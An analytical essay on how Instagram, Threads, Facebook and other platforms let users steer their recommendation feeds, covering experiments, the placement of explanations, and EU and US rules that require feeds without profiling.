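The system removes posts that conflict strongly with the user's profile. For the rest, α sets how much the user's requests count relative to predicted engagement. In an invented example, a post the user has asked to see less of has a match of −0.5 and a predicted engagement of 0.8, while a neutral post has 0 and 0.5. With α at 0.3, the unwanted post scores −0.15 + 0.56 = 0.41 and ranks above the neutral post, which scores 0.35. With α at 0.5, the unwanted post scores 0.15 and ranks below the neutral post, which scores 0.25. Pressing the same button can therefore have different results depending on α, and the paper doesn't give the value Meta uses.

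Over several months, Meta tested the full system on a random sample of adult users in the United States and Canada. It also ran a version that had the new buttons but none of the underlying system.

| Change compared with the ordinary feed | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
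| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. With the buttons alone, people clicked more, but the feed did not improve on any other measure. A product team that judged success by clicks would have rated this version above the other.

Dislikes could have fallen in the full system merely because people used the new buttons instead of the dislike button, but then they should also have fallen in the buttons-only version. The improvement is small, but it is an average that includes the many people who never use such controls, so it may be larger for those who do.

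Xu's team also checked how well Meta's ordinary ranking signals reflected what people had asked for. One signal, the predicted chance that a user will click "Show Less" on a post, barely reflected the requests. Its 90th percentile was 0.208 for posts that matched users' stated wishes and 0.199 for posts that went against them.

Unfortunately, the paper reports no questionnaire on perceived control. If users of the buttons-only version had felt as much in control as users of the full system, that would have been the clearest evidence yet of a placebo control on a real platform.

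### Showing the measured effect

Instagram's list of rejected posts is a kind of seam, but it records only what the user did. A more honest seam would show what changed as a result, for instance that cooking made up 10% of the user's feed before she pressed the button to reject a post and 7% since.

A simple before-and-after figure can mislead. The YouTube accounts that did nothing saw their topic grow by about a third, so a button that held a topic steady would have looked useless even though it was helping. If a user presses the button after an unlucky session, it can look helpful even if it does nothing. The platform could address both problems by ranking the same candidate posts twice at the same moment, once with her request and once without it, and counting the difference. Over a thousand posts, she might learn that she saw 70 about cooking and would otherwise have seen about 100. For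 a slider that just shuffled the feed, the difference would be close to zero, and the display should show that clearly.

Ranking everything twice would take more computing power and miss some of the effect, because someone who sees fewer cooking videos also watches fewer, which changes later predictions. A platform could measure this by delaying its response to the request for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Those users would have a placebo button during the delay, so they ought to agree to it first. The pooled result would also be useful to people who press a button only once or twice, whose own feeds contain too few posts to measure its effect.

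The figure would need a short note on what it counts. "Don't recommend channel" would look nearly perfect if the display counted videos from the rejected channel, but only half as good if it counted videos on the same topic. A total for the homepage would leave out the videos listed beside the one playing. A company could be tempted to pick the most flattering count. Outside researchers could check the figure with cloned accounts, as Kaplan's team did on TikTok without the company's help.

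## What platforms now show, what they let users change, and who decides

Since late 2025, Meta has given users of Instagram, Threads and Facebook new ways to ask for the posts they want. The controls on Instagram and Facebook also show users some of the interests the software has inferred from their behaviour. Instagram and Threads announced their controls without mentioning any measure of what a request had changed, such as a fall in cooking posts from 10% of a feed to 7%, so users still have to judge the effect from the posts they see. How useful these controls are depends largely on whether they show what the system has inferred, whether users can change it and see the effect, and how long the effect lasts.

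### Instagram's list of interests

Facebook's older tools worked one post at a time. Meta's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) announced "Why am I seeing this post?", the first explanation of ranking that the company built into the app. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced "Show more" and "Show less", which the company later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested".

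Instagram's control, Your Algorithm, starts from a list of topics instead. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that a user who taps an icon above her videos sees an AI-written summary of the interests that shape her recommendations. She can then ask for more or less of a topic, or type in a new one. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives an example: "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding." According to Social Media Today, tapping a topic brings up sample videos, which should help with a vague label such as "creativity".

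Instagram launched the control in the United States on 10 December 2025 for Reels, its short videos. It extended the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. By then, the control was available worldwide in English. A change made in one place applies to all three.

In a June 2026 essay, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri described what had made the list possible. A ranking system stores each post as an embedding, a set of coordinates that puts similar posts close together. Engineers have long been able to compute with these numbers but could not interpret them. Language models can now label a cluster of neighbouring posts with a name such as "men's fashion". Mosseri's reason for wanting this is close to the argument for seams: "You can't have agency over a system that lacks an interface you understand."

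Users still can't tell from a topic's name how much of the map it covers. In an invented example with two coordinates, the topic "running" is at (1, 0), a marathon diary at (0.96, 0.28) and a gym video at (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives each post's similarity to the topic, which is 0.96 for the diary and 0.80 for the gym video. If a user asks for less running and the system hides every post with a similarity above 0.9, it hides the diary but not the gym video. With a cutoff of 0.7, it hides both. Instagram has not said how widely it interprets a request, so a user who still sees gym videos can't tell whether her request failed or never covered them.

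The list also can't show why she watched a video. Someone with an injured knee may study running videos to find out what went wrong, and "Running" would appear on her list as if she were a keen runner. She can at least correct the list, whereas Brown's fictional Farah could not correct the feed that gave her a false idea of herself.

Since June, Instagram has put a label such as "From Running" on posts that it recommended because of a listed interest. Tapping the label leads to similar posts or back to the settings. The labels closely resemble the badges in Braids.social, and they let a user who has just added running check that the change is bringing in running posts. They help much less when someone has asked to see less of a topic, because a post that never appears can't carry a label. People trying to avoid gambling or dieting posts therefore get weaker evidence that their settings work,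 although they may have more at stake than people who want extra running videos.

Instagram's announcement gives no duration for any of these changes. The company has put more effort into helping people find the control. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that in June 2026 it was considering placing topic controls between Reels and letting users open the list by pulling down the home screen. Mosseri cautioned that some ideas "might not work". Easier access should help, since half the people who had the chat box, RED-REC's rival, had not opened it after five minutes.

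### Requests that expire on Threads

Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how people can adjust their feed on Threads, Meta's network for short text posts. They write a public post with "Dear Algo" followed by a request, such as more posts about podcasts, and the feed adjusts for three days. Meta launched the feature in February 2026 in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom.

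The announcement describes no list of inferred interests, so users have to know what they want before they make a request. The posts a request brings in do carry text explaining why they are there, says Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*.

A Dear Algo request lasts three days. That suits one of Meta's examples, a live basketball game, but is awkward for another, avoiding talk of a television show one hasn't caught up on. Someone avoiding spoilers for a series that runs for eight weeks would have to post the request 19 times. Threads also has a control called Your Algo, where requests can last one, three or seven days. The same person would need eight of the seven-day requests.

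A fixed end date helps the user judge whether her request worked, an advantage Meta does not mention. If basketball posts become more common when the request starts and rarer when it ends, she has seen two changes that fit her request, which is better evidence than one. The second change may be harder to see, though, because whatever she watches during the three days is also used for later predictions, so some of the basketball posts may stay.

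Making requests public may discourage people from making personal ones. One of the Instagram users Hong interviewed wanted no more reminders of a former partner, which few people would want to announce to their followers. But anyone can repost another person's request and apply it to their own feed, so people who don't know what to ask for can borrow an idea from someone they follow, without relying on a menu the company wrote.

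PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that Meta has not said how it weighs a request against its other signals or against another request. A user who asks for more basketball on Monday and less sport on Tuesday can't know which request will prevail.

### Facebook's plain-language control

In October 2026 Facebook combined a list of topics with a chatbot. Users can add or remove the topics Facebook thinks they like, or tell the chatbot what they want in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The control covers both the main feed and Reels. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested".

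The follow-up question could help people like the participant in Feng and colleagues' study who objected to a picture but not to the person who had posted it. People can make that distinction in a short answer but not with a single button. The list should also help people who don't know what to type into an empty text box.

Facebook promises that recommendations "will update in real time", which describes when a user's changes take effect but not how long they last. A month later, Meta's engineers published an explanation of the system. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that a topic the user adds gets extra weight "for a limited period".

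If a system gives an added topic extra weight only temporarily, adding the topic could work more as a trial than as a lasting instruction. Suppose birdwatching posts score 0.30 for one user, and the posts they compete with score 0.40. She adds birdwatching, and the system gives it an extra 0.15, so the birdwatching posts now score 0.45 and appear. If she watches them eagerly and her predicted interest rises to 0.42, they stay after the extra weight ends. If she scrolls past most of them and the prediction remains at 0.30, they drop out when it ends.

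Giving a request temporary weight is often sensible, since people lose interest in things. It works badly for a user whose wishes conflict with her habits, such as someone who wants more long articles but keeps stopping at short videos. Mosseri complains in his essay that ranking systems learn from what people tap and watch without letting them say what they want. If an added topic receives only temporary weight, what people tap and watch will still eventually determine what the feed shows.

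| | Instagram, Your Algorithm | Threads, Dear Algo | Facebook, Your Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred interests | List of topics with a summary | None described | List of topics |
| What the user can do | Add topics, ask for more or less | Request more or less of something in a public post | Add or remove topics, or describe a wish in words |
| Sign of the effect | Label on posts from a listed interest | Text on the posts that result | Recommendations that update at once |
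| Duration | Not stated | Three days | Extra weight for added topics for a limited period |

Some journalists doubt that the controls do much. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* describes Your Algorithm as giving people "at least the illusion" of influence. The audits of feedback buttons covered YouTube and TikTok, so they don't show whether Instagram's controls work. Kaplan's method of cloning accounts would be a good way to test them, since one clone could remove a topic from its list while another kept it.

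### TikTok, YouTube, X and Bluesky

Other platforms have added controls that answer fewer of the four questions. TikTok has sliders for broad topics, and in November 2025 it announced one for AI-generated videos. The sliders let people ask for more or less of categories that TikTok chose in advance, but don't show them what it has inferred about them. In the same month, YouTube began testing Your Custom Feed, which lets people type a request on the home page. Like Dear Algo, it depends on users knowing what they want.

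X took the opposite course and released source code for its main recommended feed in January 2026. PPC Land notes that the code revealed the type of neural network X uses and its reliance on predicted engagement. Researchers can learn from the code, but a user can't use it to find out why she keeps seeing posts about cryptocurrency, because the answer depends on her own history and on numbers the network learned in training. Publishing the code also doesn't give her any way to adjust her feed.

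Bluesky, a network with a design similar to X's, has let outsiders build feeds since 2023. Anyone with the skills can write a ranking and publish it as a feed, and other users can add it to their app and switch between several. Their choice lasts until they change it, and its effect is obvious because the whole feed changes. The feed's builder determines how much users can see of how it works. This control differs from a list of topics because the company no longer decides alone which rankings exist. However, users still depend on somebody to build and maintain a feed that suits them.

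### Topics, but not friends

Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, an article for the technology site Engadget, that when Your Algorithm reached Instagram's main feed, it still gave people no way to ask for more from the accounts they followed. Hutchinson likewise found that the features Instagram was testing in June did not address some of users' biggest requests.

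FeedVis users had a similar complaint in 2013. They disagreed more with Facebook's choices about friends than with its choices about stories. The Your Algorithm feature lets users adjust topics, which would not have helped the FeedVis participant whose brother appeared in the feed only sometimes.

Mosseri accepts part of the complaint. He writes that choosing whom to follow used to be a real way to shape one's feed, and that it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. He says Instagram is working on requests about people, moods and types of content. But he argues against simply going back, because most personal posts have moved to private messages and to stories, which vanish after a day, and a feed in which one friend in fifty posts something polished isn't interesting. At that rate, a user with 200 friends would have four posts to see.

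Some people may want to see only posts from friends and accounts they follow, and Meta offers ways to do that. Meta's *User Control*, a list the company updated in March 2026, includes a chronological feed of followed accounts, a feed of favourite accounts and, on Facebook, a tab for friends. Users can also "snooze" suggested posts, but only for 30 days at a time. Most of these options are separate from the main feed and don't change its mix of posts from friends and strangers.

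Meta has a commercial reason to let users choose topics rather than limit recommended posts. According to PPC Land, improvements to its recommendations raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in the second quarter of 2025. A user who asks for more running and less skateboarding still sees as many posts from strangers, while a request for fewer of those posts would cut into the part of the feed that has been growing. Mosseri argues that giving people more say is in Instagram's interest as a business, and for topics he may well be right. A harder test of that principle would be whether Meta offers an equally prominent control over the share of recommended posts.

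### How far users have to go for an explanation

The new controls join many older notices and menus. *Behind the Feed* examined 210 of these cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, and recorded the steps needed to reach each one. It found that 55% offered no direct action, 29% let the user act on a single item, such as by hiding a post, 11% let the user change a preference, and 5% offered a way to contest a decision.

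Only 18% of the cues appeared where the user met the decision they concerned. The rest needed a median of two actions if they were in a post's menu, four if they were in the settings, and five if they were in help or policy pages. The position was worse for ranking than for advertising:

| | Ranking (114 cues) | Advertising (67 cues) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible where the decision appears | 9% | 36% |
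| Linked to a history, log or public record | 7% | 25% |
| Offered a way to contest the decision | 2% | 0% |

The paper suggests that advertising does better partly because platforms already have systems for disclosing ads, including public archives. This is encouraging because it implies that the small figures for ranking are not due to a technical limit. Companies could log why a post appeared, just as they log who paid for an ad.

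The platforms rarely explained what their controls would do. Only 9% of all cues stated the scope or duration of a choice, and 86% of the cues that allowed some action did not. A user who presses "see less" usually can't tell whether she has affected one post, a topic or her recommendations in general. *Behind the Feed* warns that such buttons can become "ritual actions". That description fits the Instagram users who kept pressing "Not interested" because they believed five presses might be enough. Dear Algo's three-day duration is unusually clear by comparison. Instagram's "From Running" label appears on the post itself and leads straight to a control, a combination found in only 9% of the 210 cues.

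The counts treat a label that millions of people see daily and a page that almost nobody opens as one cue each, so they describe what platforms have built better than what people encounter. They are also a snapshot of apps that change constantly. The paper did not measure whether anyone understood the cues or whether the explanations were accurate. Its best point is that a platform can provide an explanation but put it so many taps away that few people will reach it, which the paper calls "compliance by displacement". Outsiders can check for this by counting the taps, without access to the ranking.

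### Seeing a system and having power over it

Better placement would not satisfy critics who think transparency is the wrong goal. Mike Ananny, who had asked Google's engineers about the Grindr recommendation, and Kate Crawford make this case in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that, contrary to common assumptions, people can see much of a system without understanding it. Even those who understand it may be unable to hold anyone responsible, because exposure changes an organisation's behaviour only if somebody can shame or punish it.

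They also object that transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information alone. The same criticism can be made of Your Algorithm. A user can edit her list of topics, but the company decides for everyone how many recommended posts the feed contains, how many ads it carries, and how much users' requests count against predicted engagement. If the feed still disappoints her, having the list may lead her to think she set it up badly, as people did with Vaccaro's random slider.

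Supporters of seams can reply that people don't have to act alone. Yelp users compared notes about the review filter and together worked out what none of them could have established separately. Instagram lets users share their list of interests with followers, and a large collection of these lists could reveal patterns that no one person could see. If hundreds of people removed gambling from their lists and then took screenshots of gambling posts they were still shown, they would have the start of a complaint that a journalist or regulator could investigate.

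Collective use of a control can also serve narrower ends. In *Forget 'Subscribe'*, a July article for the music trade, Houghton (2026) recommends that artists teach fans to use the controls on Instagram, Threads and TikTok so that the artists reach more people. The fans get posts they presumably want, but the campaign is a form of marketing and does not make the platform accountable for its ranking.

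I think the reply succeeds only where someone has to respond to the complaint.

Users can rarely contest a ranking inside the apps. Meta's list of controls includes appeals against its content decisions but none against rankings, and *Behind the Feed* found a way to contest the decision in only two of 114 ranking cues. A complaint about ranking therefore usually has to go to a regulator or a court.

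### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives such complaints a legal basis. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems, in plain language, in their terms and conditions. The terms must give the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the feed appears.

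Article 38 adds that platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer, for each recommendation system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the obvious way to comply.

On the four questions, these articles require less than Instagram's list already provides. Platforms must describe the ranking in general terms, but need not list what the system has inferred about a particular user. A company can put that description in its terms and conditions, the sort of page that took a median of five actions to reach. Neither article requires a platform to show what a user's choice changed or expressly states how long a choice must last. The law is stronger than the voluntary controls in one respect, because it lets users refuse profiling altogether,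 whether or not the company wants to offer that choice.

Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, argued in court that these were hard to find and that the apps returned users to the profiled feed. On 2 October 2025, in urgent proceedings shortly before a national election, a court in Amsterdam largely agreed. It ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice in place when they moved to another part of the app or restarted it. The penalty for non-compliance was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

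The case is a good but limited answer to Ananny and Crawford. Bits of Freedom used evidence any user could see, which was where the option was and what happened after she chose it. It did not need to know any ranking weights. But this evidence was useful because Article 38 already gave users a right to the option, and a court could enforce that right with a penalty. An American user with the same screenshots could not have relied on that law.

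The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of ads and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Data access matters for feeds too, because it makes outside audits easier. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback and the highly personalised recommendation system. Preliminary findings are not a final decision, and the company can respond to them.

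### An opt-out for American teenagers

In the United States, state governments have taken the lead. Engadget reported on 4 December 2026 that Meta's settlement with state attorneys general includes an opt-out for teenagers. The opt-out's value will depend partly on how easily a teenager can find it and whether her choice lasts, which are the points the Amsterdam court examined.

It will also depend on how many teenagers use the opt-out, because nothing changes for those who don't. In the main experiment by Hsu and colleagues, about 70% of the people who had a slider never used it, even though it sat next to the feed.
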